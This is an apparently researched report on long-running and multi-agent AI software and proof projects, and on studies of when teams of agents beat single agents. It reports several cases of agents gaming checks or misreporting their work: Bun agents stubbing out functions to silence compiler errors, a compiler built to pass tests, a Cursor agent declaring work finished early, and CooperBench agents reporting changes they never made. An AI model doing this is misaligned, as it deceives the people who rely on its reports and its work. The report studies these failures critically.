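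The proof is more than 150 times as long as the largest reference program in SpecBench, where larger programs tended to have more hidden faults. Size does not have that effect with a proof checker, which rejects a false step in file 90,000 just as it would in file 1, so the agent can repair the step before anything else depends on it. Checking each step lets long runs succeed despite occasional errors, and a proof checker catches practically every error. Length alone therefore does not put a piece of work beyond AI models.

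The proof did not come from a long unsupervised run, though. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites *Quanta Magazine*'s account of months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge began with an easier version of the mathematics and then directed the work towards a setting in which two ideas could be combined. Near the end, Claude made a suggestion that Alpöge considers crucial. The checker could confirm each finished step but could not identify which approach was worth months of effort, so the project relied on a specialist in number theory for that judgement.

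Other mathematical results needed much less help. *Quanta* contrasts Alpöge's method with OpenAI's release of 377 results in October, most of which came from a single prompt. These results are better evidence that AI can work unsupervised, and they suggest that only some hard problems require expert guidance.

A proof checker also doesn't test for much of what people want from a proof, such as brevity and readability. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A version of 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original, appeared on 25 November and also passed the checks. The checks did not show that the original was far longer than necessary. As of 22 November, Rubinstein's readable guide to the proof was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove.

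A successful check also doesn't verify anything outside the code. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. They showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written proof published with it, so the successful check of the Lean code did not verify the written proof.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of catastrophic risk from AI, argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). He says this unfortunately includes making AI better at building AI. The disagreement is over how much work has a definite test. It is easy to measure whether a training program runs faster, although the graphics-processor study found that even this measurement could mislead.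 There is no comparable test for whether a research direction is promising or a safety evaluation measures the right thing, and METR found in November that models still fell short on tasks of that kind.

Much software is harder to check than a proof but easier to check than a matter of judgement. When an agent translates a program into another language, the new program's output can be compared with the old one's for any input that somebody thinks to try. SWE-Marathon's compiler task uses an existing compiler in this way, and the converted game on Cotra's list of long projects is similar. A new product has nothing to be compared with, so someone has to write the tests first. If the agent writes them and has misunderstood the user's request, the same mistake can end up in both the program and its tests, and the program will pass.

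## Dividing one project among many agents

A test can show that one agent's part of a program works, but if a hundred agents share the project, each part also has to fit with what the other ninety-nine are writing at the same time. The fifth premise, coordination, is that agents can make their parts fit together without a person's help.

A project is easier to divide among agents when its pieces are independent, meaning that an agent can finish any one without knowing how the others turn out. Two pieces are dependent if one needs the other's result, if both require changes to the same file, or if both rest on a shared decision, such as how the program represents a date. Two agents working separately may make that decision differently.

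Agent teams handle dependence with methods that human programmers already use:

- A **shared file** lists the tasks and which agent is doing each one.
- A **lock** reserves a task or a file for one agent until that agent releases it.
- A **merge** combines changes that agents made on separate copies of the code. Git does this automatically unless two agents changed the same lines. That is a merge conflict, and an agent or a person has to resolve it.
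- **Roles** make some agents responsible for dividing or checking the work and others for carrying it out.

Parts of a project still depend on each other when agents use locks, merges or roles. Locks make agents wait, merges postpone the problem until the work is done, and roles leave it to whichever agent divides the project.

### Twenty equal agents and one lock

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tried several of these methods while building a web browser. The project began in November 2025 as a side project of Wilson Lin, a Cursor engineer. A single agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 wrote small pieces of code well, but it lost track of the overall project and kept stopping to report success. Lin then switched to teams of agents.

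*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes a first team in which all the agents were equal. Each agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. The file had a lock to prevent two agents from claiming the same task, but agents held it too long or failed to release it, and some crashed while holding it. Others changed the file without taking the lock.

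Even when the lock worked correctly, twenty agents got through only as much work as two or three. If each agent needs the lock for a fraction f of its working time, then

maximum output of the team = 1/f agents' worth of work

however many agents there are. An output of two or three agents' worth is what one would expect if each agent held the lock for between a third and a half of its working time.

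Lin replaced the lock with a rule that any agent could read the file at any time, but could write to it only if the file hadn't changed since that agent read it. This was more robust, but the agents still made small, safe changes and avoided difficult tasks. None took responsibility for a feature from start to finish, and they kept changing the code for long periods without making progress.

### Planners, workers and a judge

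Cursor next gave its agents separate roles. A planner set out the work, a lead agent handed out tasks, and each worker dealt only with its own task. When the workers had finished, a judge decided whether the goal had been met or another round was needed. This solved most of the coordination problems, but Lin's longer account from February, *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes two remaining weaknesses. Each round took as long as its slowest worker, and the plan could not change until the next round.

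Lin then combined the planner and the lead agent and dropped the judge, because agents were reasonably good at following instructions to the end. The combined agent had too much to do. It went to sleep at random, stopped other agents, wrote code itself when it should have delegated, and declared the project finished before it was.

The final design has a tree of planners. The root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can give part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide that part again. Workers take tasks from the planners, work on their own copies of the code and don't communicate with each other. When a worker finishes, it sends its planner a report of what it did, what it found and any concerns. In a demonstration for the programmer Simon Willison on 22 January, one machine had been running for 46 hours and had nine planners, with 111 tasks in progress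 and 232 finished.

Lin told Willison (2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*) that the project had about 2,000 agents running at once at its peak. Most of their changes merged without conflict because the planners had divided the work into parts that rarely overlapped.

Cursor had also created an integrator, an agent that checked the quality of all finished work and merged it. Hundreds of workers had to wait for it. The system peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour, which would have given a single integrator about 3.6 seconds for each. Changing its instructions didn't help, so Lin removed the role and let workers resolve conflicts themselves.

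Lin accepted that more errors got into the shared code without an integrator. When Cursor required every commit to be fully correct, one small mistake could stop the whole team, because many agents would try to fix it at once and overwrite each other's repairs. When Cursor allowed small errors, other agents usually fixed them within a few commits. Lin reports that the error rate stayed low and steady, but concludes that such a system needs a separate, cleaned-up version of the code for release.

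### Whether the browser worked

Cursor published the browser, called FastRender, on 14 January 2026 without such a version. The agents had run for close to a week and written over a million lines of code. Two days later a pseudonymous programmer, embedding-shapes (2026), reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the code failed to compile, with 34 errors, and that none of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly either. Cursor had merged recent changes even though the automatic checks were failing. embedding-shapes pointed out that Cursor had never said the browser worked, but had given that impression.

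Lin replied that the experimental harness sometimes left the code incomplete but that the code did converge, and uploaded a newer version that fixed the build. On 19 January, Willison (2026), in a post with the same title as Lin's, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, followed the new instructions and got a working browser. Google's home page was legible, but its buttons had the wrong style and a huge plus sign appeared beside one of them. JavaScript, which most modern sites need, was off because an agent had disabled it while others were still building support for it.

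The broken commits are only weak evidence of failure, because 100 commits represent about six minutes of work at the peak rate, and a team that tolerates small errors may rarely have code that compiles at any given moment. But this doesn't excuse Cursor for publishing a version that didn't compile. A compiler checks code quickly and reliably, and running it once before publication would have revealed the problem.

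A second dispute was over whether the agents had built the browser "from scratch", as Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said of its rendering engine. A commenter called nindalf found that the code relied on libraries from Servo, another browser engine, to read web pages and style sheets, and on an existing JavaScript engine. Lin told Willison that the agents had chosen these libraries and that the instructions hadn't said which parts to write themselves. One agent added the JavaScript engine to avoid waiting for the one that other agents were still writing. It no longer depended on their work, but this went against the purpose of the project. In a later run, Lin listed the libraries that agents could not use.

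The visible faults convinced Willison that FastRender wasn't just a wrapper around an existing browser. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gave the code 1.3 stars out of 5 for maintainability, in the bottom 5% of systems the firm sees. The firm estimates that changes would take about four times as long as in a well-built system. It sells tools for finding such problems, so it has an interest in the result, but it used the same model it applies to other companies' software.

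The amount of code is also a poor guide to what the agents achieved. Later that month, embedding-shapes directed a single agent for three days and built a simple browser in 20,000 lines, without outside Rust libraries (Willison, 2026, *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*). The browser may do less than FastRender, but it shows that a basic browser doesn't need a million lines. It is weak evidence about unsupervised work, because a person directed the agent throughout.

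### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

Anthropic's best-known project of this kind had far fewer agents and no planner. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026, describes how the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini gave 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 the job of writing a compiler for the C programming language, with the goal of compiling the Linux operating-system kernel. The agents had no internet access.

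Each agent worked in its own container and claimed tasks as follows:

1. The agent writes a small text file named after the task, such as the handling of "if" statements, in a shared folder. If another agent has just claimed the same task, Git rejects the second claim and the agent has to choose something else.
2. It does the work on its own copy of the code, then brings in the other agents' changes and resolves any conflicts.
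3. It uploads the result and deletes the text file, which releases the lock.
4. The harness starts a new session in a fresh container, and the new session looks for another task.

Cursor's agents had struggled with locks, but in Carlini's project each lock covered one task, so agents waited only if they tried to take the same task. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents generally resolved them. Agents usually chose the most obvious next problem, though Carlini gave a few of them special jobs, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation.

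This worked well while hundreds of test programs were failing, because the failures were independent and each agent could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to get a different small open-source program to compile.

The Linux kernel was different because it is one very large program that either builds or doesn't. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's fixes, so adding agents no longer helped. The lock could not prevent this duplicated work because "compile the kernel" was a single task, and nobody yet knew which smaller tasks it contained.

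Carlini used GCC, a widely used C compiler that already compiles Linux correctly, to solve the problem. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the selected files weren't causing the failure. If it failed, at least one of them was, and the agent could narrow the search by handing some back to GCC. For example, halving 64 suspect files each time would find one faulty file in six rounds. Since each agent had a different selection, the agents found different bugs in different files and could work in parallel again. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and Carlini needed a further technique to find those.

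### What the compiler cost and what it lacked

The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. It used 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens, at a cost of just under $20,000. The finished compiler has about 100,000 lines, so

cost per session = $20,000 ÷ 2,000 = $10

cost per line = $20,000 ÷ 100,000 = $0.20

An average session read about a million tokens and wrote 70,000, but added only about 50 lines to the final program. So the agents used most of these tokens to find their way around the code, test and rewrite. The 20 cents does not include Carlini's time, or the years of work other people had put into GCC and the test suites.

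The compiler can build a version of Linux 6.9 that starts on three types of processor. It also compiles several large programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the game Doom. Carlini lists what remained unfinished:

- On ordinary PC processors, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes of code for this stage, where Linux allows 32, so it calls GCC instead.
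- The agents had only begun to write an assembler and a linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program. Both still had bugs, and Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration.
- The programs it produces run more slowly than GCC's, even with all of its own optimisations switched on and all of GCC's switched off.
- It can't compile every C program, so it is not a replacement for an ordinary compiler.

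Carlini tried hard to get the agents to fix several of these, but new features and repairs often broke something that already worked. The compiler had nearly reached the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do.

Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system, read the code and its history. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) called the compiler a "competent textbook implementation", of the kind a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project. Several design choices seemed aimed at passing the tests, and Lattner expected the compiler to do poorly on programs unlike those in the tests. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues measured the same pattern in SpecBench, where large programs passed nearly all their visible tests but failed many hidden ones.

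Lattner found nothing novel in the design, which follows decades of published work on compilers. The first major commit set out the basic structure of the whole system. That probably made coordination easier, because compilers have standard parts that connect in well-understood ways. Sixteen agents that already knew how compilers are usually built could agree on the design without discussing it. A project without a familiar design would be a harder test of coordination.

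### Thirty thousand agents and a textbook

*Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that kept the kind of gate Cursor had removed. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 translated a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics, more than 500 pages long, into Lean. About 30,000 agents worked on it over a week, hundreds of them in parallel. They completed all 340 target theorems and definitions, in 130,000 lines of code.

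Sketcher agents first wrote each chapter's definitions and theorems in Lean without proofs, and prover agents then filled in the proofs. Anything that affected several proofs went into a folder of open problems, and maintainer agents took their tasks from it. A change could enter the shared code only if the code still compiled and two reviewers approved. One reviewer compared the mathematics with the book, and the other checked code quality.

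Reviewers made up 45% of the agents but used only 6% of the tokens. Waiting to merge was a bigger problem than reviewing. Changes entered the shared code one at a time, and by the time an agent's turn came, other changes had often made its work out of date. Some agents revised their work repeatedly, then gave up and reported a new problem. The system then launched more maintainers to solve that problem, which made the queue longer.

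About 16,400 agents, not counting reviewers, could submit changes, and the system merged the work of about 3,500 of them, or 21%. Agents that the system dropped, mostly when the team restarted it after technical faults, used more than half of all tokens. Agents that reported they couldn't continue until someone else had solved a different problem used another 10%. The system did not record which tasks depended on which, so it put their tasks back in the queue.

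The most persistent failures involved shared definitions. Agents working on different chapters defined the same type of object three times. An attempt to replace these with one common definition temporarily raised the number to four. So much code depended on one of the original three that the agents kept it and proved it equivalent to the new one.

Two other agents wrote different definitions of a complicated operation called the Bender–Knuth involution. Both definitions were wrong, an error Lean can't detect. Provers proved the statements that happened to hold under the faulty definitions. When a proof was impossible, they wrote comments and counterexamples but didn't trace the problem to the definitions.

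Gloeckle and colleagues found that both strict and loose rules caused problems. Under strict rules about documenting obstacles, some agents became "LLM bureaucrats" that recorded why a distant problem prevented them from working. Under looser rules, agents showed more initiative but duplicated code and used conflicting conventions. Gloeckle and colleagues recommend starting with loose rules and tightening them towards the end. Lin similarly thought the right amount of structure is "somewhere in the middle".

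The estimated cost was $100,000, or about 77 cents a line and $200 a page. Gloeckle and colleagues say a team of human experts would cost roughly the same, and they think better organisation alone could cut the cost by a factor of three to ten.

### Translating Bun

In May 2026, a larger project produced software that people now use every day. Bun, which Anthropic owns, is a program for running JavaScript outside a browser. Its founder, Jarred Sumner, used agents to translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust, mostly with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains the method.

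The agents got in each other's way within two minutes. They shared one copy of the code, and several ran Git commands that set aside or discard all unsaved changes, including other agents'. A separate copy for each agent would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned the commands and divided 64 agents among four copies.

Translating file by file gave each agent an independent task, but the compiler then reported about 16,000 errors in the result. Sumner's harness saved the errors in a list, grouped them by package and file, and divided them among the agents, so they again had thousands of separate tasks. The harness ran the compiler only at the start of each round so that the agents would not interfere with each other. For each agent making changes, two others looked for faults. These reviewers saw only the changes, not the reasoning behind them, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

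Some agents removed compiler errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. They often added a long comment explaining why this was acceptable. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

The translation took 11 days and added over a million lines. It had to pass Bun's existing test suite, which contains about a million checks and doesn't depend on the language Bun is written in. The new version has been part of Claude Code since 17 June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the change. The translation would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices, according to Willison (2026).

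### How much people contributed

The four projects compare as follows:

| Project | Agents | Duration | Lines | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's browser (January) | About 2,000 at once, at peak | About a week | Over 1 million | Not published |
| C compiler (February) | 16 at once | Two weeks | 100,000 | $0.20 |
| Mathematics textbook (March) | About 30,000 in total | One week | 130,000 | $0.77 |
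| Bun translation (May) | 64 at once | 11 days | Over 1 million | Under $0.17 |

A line of Lean proof takes a very different amount of work from a line of translated Rust, so the costs per line don't show which team was more efficient.

Cursor's browser project comes closest to the definition of unsupervised work. Once a run had started, people could stop it but not steer it, and the longest lasted about a week. Between runs, Lin redesigned the team of agents several times and rewrote its goals. Vague instructions to implement web standards had led agents to work on features that few sites use. An early version also had a structure that could not grow into a full browser, which Lin blamed on the original instructions.

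Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain Servo and writes as polyglotfacto, went further, arguing that AI can't write a browser engine unsupervised and that an expert in web standards should design the structure. A later Cursor run is some evidence against this. Agents split the program into many self-contained packages, which left it badly broken, but they had it working again within a few days. However, Lin's revised instructions guided that run too.

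The C compiler project had more human help while the work was under way. Carlini kept watching for mistakes and writing tests to catch them, but did not direct individual agents. When new features began to break old ones, Carlini added automatic checks that blocked such changes. Carlini also came up with the GCC comparison that got all 16 agents moving again. The agents worked unsupervised for long stretches, but not for the whole two weeks.

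Gloeckle and colleagues adjusted the textbook system a few times and sometimes paused it to have separate agents investigate what was blocking progress. They avoided studying the proofs. Sumner was much more involved, spending three hours on a translation guide before the start and most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and correcting the process.

The most supervised project produced the most dependable result, and the least supervised produced the buggiest. This doesn't prove that supervision was the reason, because Sumner also had a newer model, a working program to copy and a far better test suite, while Cursor's agents were building something new.

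In all four projects, though, a person worked out why the agents were getting in each other's way and changed the system. At Cursor, a person replaced the equal agents' lock with a planner, and the compiler agents kept overwriting each other's fixes until Carlini stepped in. People may not have to do this again for every project. Lin says the final Cursor harness has needed no major changes, and Anthropic reports that its developers used similar methods to translate ten software packages in a month, each tens to hundreds of thousands of lines long.

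## When more agents do better than one

None of these four projects ran a single agent with the same time or money, so they can't show what the extra agents added. A team can beat a single agent just by using more tokens. It can also finish sooner, because its members work at the same time. Or it may get a better result from the same number of tokens, because the agents divide the work well and share what they learn.

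A team of agents that beats a single agent with four times the budget may have won only because it spent more. Comparing them at equal cost removes that advantage, and comparing them at equal time shows whether working in parallel is faster. Many published comparisons hold neither cost nor time equal.

### How large a team should be

A simple model shows how the time a project takes depends on the size of the team. Suppose the project includes s hours of serial work, which one agent has to do while the others wait, such as choosing the design. The agents can divide another w hours of work equally. Each agent also adds c hours of coordination, for briefing it, merging its changes and resolving conflicts. With n agents, the project takes

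T(n) = s + w/n + cn

Adding agents shrinks the middle term and increases the last one. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at n = √(w/c). With s = 10, w = 100 and c = 0.25 hours, the best team has √400 = 20 agents:

| Agents | Serial work | Divided work | Coordination | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 0.25 | 110.25 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 1.25 | 31.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 22.5 |
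| 20 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 25 | 36 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few agents. Going from 10 agents to 20 saves only two and a half hours, and a team of 100 is slower than a team of five. If coordination time grew with the square of the team's size, as it might if every agent had to keep track of every other, the best team would have only six agents and take about 36 hours.

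The numbers are invented, and the model assumes that a divided project turns out as well as an undivided one. But the model explains why Cursor's 20 agents achieved so little when they shared a single lock, since waiting for the lock had the same effect as a very large c.

### Research questions that split into parts

Searching for information usually splits into independent parts. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes an early success in which an orchestrator running on Claude Opus 4 handed parts of a question to subagents running on Claude Sonnet 4. On Anthropic's internal test, this team of agents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. When asked for all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500, the team found them, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

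The team also had a much larger token budget. Anthropic's agents used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its teams used about 15 times as many. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) puts the ratio of a team's token use to a single agent's at 3.75. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use explained 80% of the variation in results. Anthropic concluded that teams work mainly because they help to use enough tokens for the task.

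A single agent might not have used the same budget as well, because everything it read would have had to fit in one context window. Coordination still caused problems, and early versions of the system started 50 subagents for simple questions. After one vague instruction, a subagent researched the 2021 car-chip shortage while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a December 2025 study by researchers at Google and MIT, compared 260 configurations on six benchmarks. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Agenten-Teams*, the effect of using several agents ranged from a gain of 80.8% on financial analysis that splits easily to a loss of 70% on planning tasks in which each step builds on the last. The team-size model would predict little gain on such planning tasks, because nearly all the work is serial, but it would not predict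 worse answers. Splitting dependent steps among agents must therefore itself make the answers worse, probably because agents lose information when they hand work over.

### Building software with and without subagents

Two studies from autumn 2026 tested whether subagents help to build complete programs. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex 30 randomly chosen tasks from each of two benchmarks. In NL2Repo, the agent builds a software library from a written description. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a program from a written description and a working copy that it can run for comparison. Both benchmarks score the result with hidden tests. Codex either worked alone or was allowed to start up to 20 subagents, in which case it typically started 7 to 10.

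In *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), Vals AI, which evaluates models, had either a single agent or an orchestrator with up to five subagents build 50 web applications, each from a product description. It also varied the reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning a model does before it acts.

| Model | Test | Score alone | Score with subagents | Cost with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
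| GPT-5.6 Sol | NL2Repo | 67.7% | 70.6% | 3.8 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ProgramBench | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 times |
| GPT-6 Sol | ProgramBench | 69.5% | 71.0% | 3.1 times |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | ProgramBench | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6 times |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium effort | Web applications | 77.6% | 84.9% | 2.5 times |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum effort | Web applications | 89.0% | 90.4% | 1.8 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | Web applications | 91.5% | 91.2% | 2.2 times |
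| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | Web applications | 89.8% | 93.2% | 5.1 times |

Adding agents brings small gains at substantial extra cost. In Vals AI's results, only the 7.3-point gain for GPT-6 Sol at medium effort was statistically significant. In Lyu and colleagues' study, two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, more than the usual effect of adding subagents. A single task accounts for more than half of GPT-6.1 Sol's gain. When Lyu and colleagues compared the setups at equal cost, the single agent matched or beat the team on both benchmarks.

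It was also sometimes better to spend the money on a single agent with more effort or a different model. GPT-6 Sol working alone at maximum effort cost $4.82 per application and scored higher than its medium-effort team, which cost $3.07. Opus 5.5 working alone at medium effort cost $4.08 and scored slightly higher than GPT-6 Sol's maximum-effort team, which cost $8.54.

Whether subagents saved time depended on the benchmark and on how the orchestrator organised them. On NL2Repo, the team had passed 47% of the tests after five minutes, compared with 17% for the single agent, because those tests check each part of the library separately. The team had no early lead on ProgramBench, where no test can pass until an agent has connected the parts into a working program. GPT-6 Sol's orchestrator split web applications among parallel subagents within minutes. At maximum effort, this cut the median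 time from 38 minutes to 28. Opus 5.5 usually wrote a shared plan and then started builders and testers in successive batches. At maximum effort, its teams took 174 minutes, compared with 75 for the single agent.

### Why subagents help on hard tasks

Subagents helped more with hard tasks on ProgramBench, so Lyu and colleagues studied 16 of those tasks to find out why. The average gain from subagents was 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol, 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

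The single agent did worse in large part because it stopped too early. Lyu and colleagues read 17 of GPT-5.6 Sol's solo runs, and in every one the agent stopped right after one of its own checks passed, however narrow the check. When it rebuilt a database tool, for instance, its tests never connected to a database. On a task called atlas, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the hidden tests alone and 77% with subagents. Adding one sentence to the instructions, telling it to explore the original program thoroughly before starting, raised its solo score to 75%.

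Across the hard tasks, that sentence raised the average score by 6.7 points and the cost by 50%, while subagents raised the cost by 275%. However, most of the improvement came from a few tasks. The median gain was 1.3 points from the sentence and 4.9 from subagents, so the sentence doesn't fully replace subagents. The sentence didn't help GPT-6.1 Sol at all. That model already worked for about twice as long before stopping and passed 88% of atlas's tests alone, and subagents added two points.

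To see how much advantage several agents still had when none could stop early, Lyu and colleagues told agents to work on three hard tasks until a long time limit ran out. They also cleared a single agent's conversation every three hours. In all six comparisons, this agent made faster progress in the first hour after clearing than one that kept its history, but it finished clearly ahead in only one. In that case, the agent that kept its history spent an hour on syntax highlighting, the only unfinished item in its notes, and passed no additional tests in the next six hours. A new team starting from the same code did no better than the restarted single agent at equal cost. Part of the benefit of subagents therefore comes from starting with an empty conversation, which a single agent can also do.

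The best evidence that dividing the work itself helps comes from the task of writing delta, a program that displays the differences between files. GPT-5.6 Sol alone wrote all 7,728 lines in one file. The team spread its code over 22 files and finished clearly ahead at equal cost, and the single agent did not catch up when restarted. Each setup was run only once on this one task, so the result may not be typical.

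On another task, the team finished well behind the single agent. Its orchestrator added a check that mistakenly rejected a common kind of line, then ran 27 tests that didn't reveal the fault because they all used one-line programs. In an extra experiment, the orchestrator wrote the core of a programming-language interpreter and assigned each of nine libraries to a subagent. Two of the libraries needed a connection to the core that no agent was responsible for. The team failed 76 tests that the single agent passed, 69 of them because of this missing connection.

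### Pairs of agents without an orchestrator

Subagents in these studies report to an orchestrator that knows the whole task. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that must reach agreement as equals. In each of its 652 tasks, two agents add different features to the same open-source code. Each sees only its own feature and works on its own copy of the code, but they can message each other at any time. The evaluators then merge their changes and run the tests for both features. The features are compatible, but the human-written solutions to them conflict in 77% of tasks.

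Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that had to add both features.

The agents used up to 20% of their steps to send messages. Messaging reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly raise the success rate. Pairs that exchanged a plan in the first message had conflicts 29% of the time, compared with 52% for the rest. But agreeing on who edits which lines does not ensure that their code works together. One pair divided the lines correctly and still failed because the agents never discussed what values their code should use.

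Khatua and colleagues read 50 of the failures to find the causes. In 42%, one agent had clearly described its plans, but the other carried on as if that work did not exist. In 32%, an agent broke a promise, for example by reporting a change that it had not made. In the rest, the agents failed to communicate, for example when one did not answer a direct question.

On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of that drop would happen even without coordination problems if each extra agent added another feature that had to work. But if the features failed independently, success would have fallen only to 57% with three agents and 47% with four, so the measured decline is steeper.

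CooperBench makes cooperation harder than usual because neither agent can see the other's code, whereas the agents that built the C compiler regularly merged each other's changes. The single agent also had the advantage of reading both descriptions. The models date from 2025, so the 25% figure is weak evidence about today's agents. But the finding that agents can avoid editing the same lines and still build incompatible parts fits what happened with the textbook's duplicate definitions.

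### Adding agents only when the work calls for it

Most multi-agent systems assign roles before anyone knows what the task involves. Shen, Wu and colleagues compared six such designs with a single agent in *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026). They found that agents in the multi-agent designs went off track two to five times as often as the single agent, nearly always by repeating something already tried. Between 4% and 30% of the messages were irrelevant to the agent that received them.

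Their alternative, GAD, starts with one agent, which can ask to split its task at any point:

1. The agent proposes subtasks. Each has a goal, conditions for completion and a list of the other results it needs.
2. A simple program checks the proposal and starts an agent on each subtask once the results it needs are ready. That agent receives those results and the original instruction.
3. When an agent reports that it has finished, the system runs any available tests, and a fresh copy of the model reviews the evidence. Only approved results go to other agents.
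4. The first agent combines the results and must pass the same kind of check against the original instruction.

The success rates with Claude Sonnet 4.6 were:

| System | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 command-line tasks) | SWE-Bench Pro (51 hard software tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single-agent harness | 57.3% | 64.7% |
| Best other multi-agent system | 65.2% | 43.1% |
| GAD without collaboration | 67.4% | 52.9% |
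| GAD | 71.9% | 66.7% |

On the command-line tasks, GAD beat the best single agent by 14.6 points, and still led by about 10 when Shen and colleagues switched collaboration off. Most of its lead there came from its checks and record-keeping, which a single agent could also use. Collaboration mattered more on the software tasks, but GAD beat the best single agent by only two points on those. The choice of harness made a much bigger difference, as single agents using the same model scored between 27.5% and 64.7% on the software tasks depending on the harness.

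GAD also used fewer tokens than other teams. On command-line tasks that both systems solved, it used a median of about 50,000 tokens, compared with 105,000 to 170,000 for typical multi-agent systems and 2.6 million for a harness designed for long tasks. It saved tokens largely because it split only 15 of the 89 tasks among agents. When Shen and colleagues reran those 15 without splitting, the number solved fell from seven to three. The sample is small, but the results suggest that splitting helps when an agent has first found a reason to split the task. The token comparison excludes tasks that either system failed, so it may not hold for the hardest work.

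### Forty-five agents looking for security flaws

In an August 2026 study, Anthropic tested how agents cooperate on a task that requires little cooperation. Forty-five agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to particular sections of the code.

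With Claude Mythos Preview, the cooperating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 9.9 per million, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 3.2 per million. But about half of the flaws the team found were outside the core code to which Anthropic had restricted the independent agents. In the core code alone, the team found roughly five per million tokens, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on that basis.

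Much of the team's advantage therefore came from being free to look where flaws were easiest to find. The experiment had no group of agents that could search anywhere but not communicate, so we can't tell how much the forum helped. The agents used their freedom to build their own tools and specialise in particular kinds of flaw, which resembles cooperation. Anthropic expects this way of working to beat uncoordinated searching in future.

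Anthropic also calls the methods complementary, because only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. But the independent agents found only 21 flaws, so running both methods would have added just nine to the team's 266. Changing the model made a larger difference than adding the second method. Cooperating agents on Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws in total.

### Ten to eighty agents building a game

In the same study, Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. The parts of a game depend on each other, so the agents had to work together. Some teams organised themselves, some received a list of roles, and some had one agent as chief executive. The structure made little difference. All the games were bad, with confusing controls and a pace too fast or too slow for human players.

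Anthropic measured cooperation in two ways. One was the share of proposed changes that the agents merged into the shared code. The other, called code sharing, was how much of the code in an agent's files other agents had written. The models behaved very differently:

- **Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6** worked on the same files but merged few of their changes, and the share fell steeply as teams grew. With 80 agents they proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively, and abandoned many that conflicted.
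- **Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview** merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files.
- **Claude Sonnet 5**, the newest model in the test, merged most of its changes while also working on files that other agents had written.

A high merge rate alone is therefore weak evidence of cooperation, since agents can achieve it by avoiding each other. Sonnet 5's result is more encouraging, but its games were also poor. Anthropic attributes the low quality to the models' poor taste in games, which better coordination would not fix.

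### Using one agent or training many to cooperate

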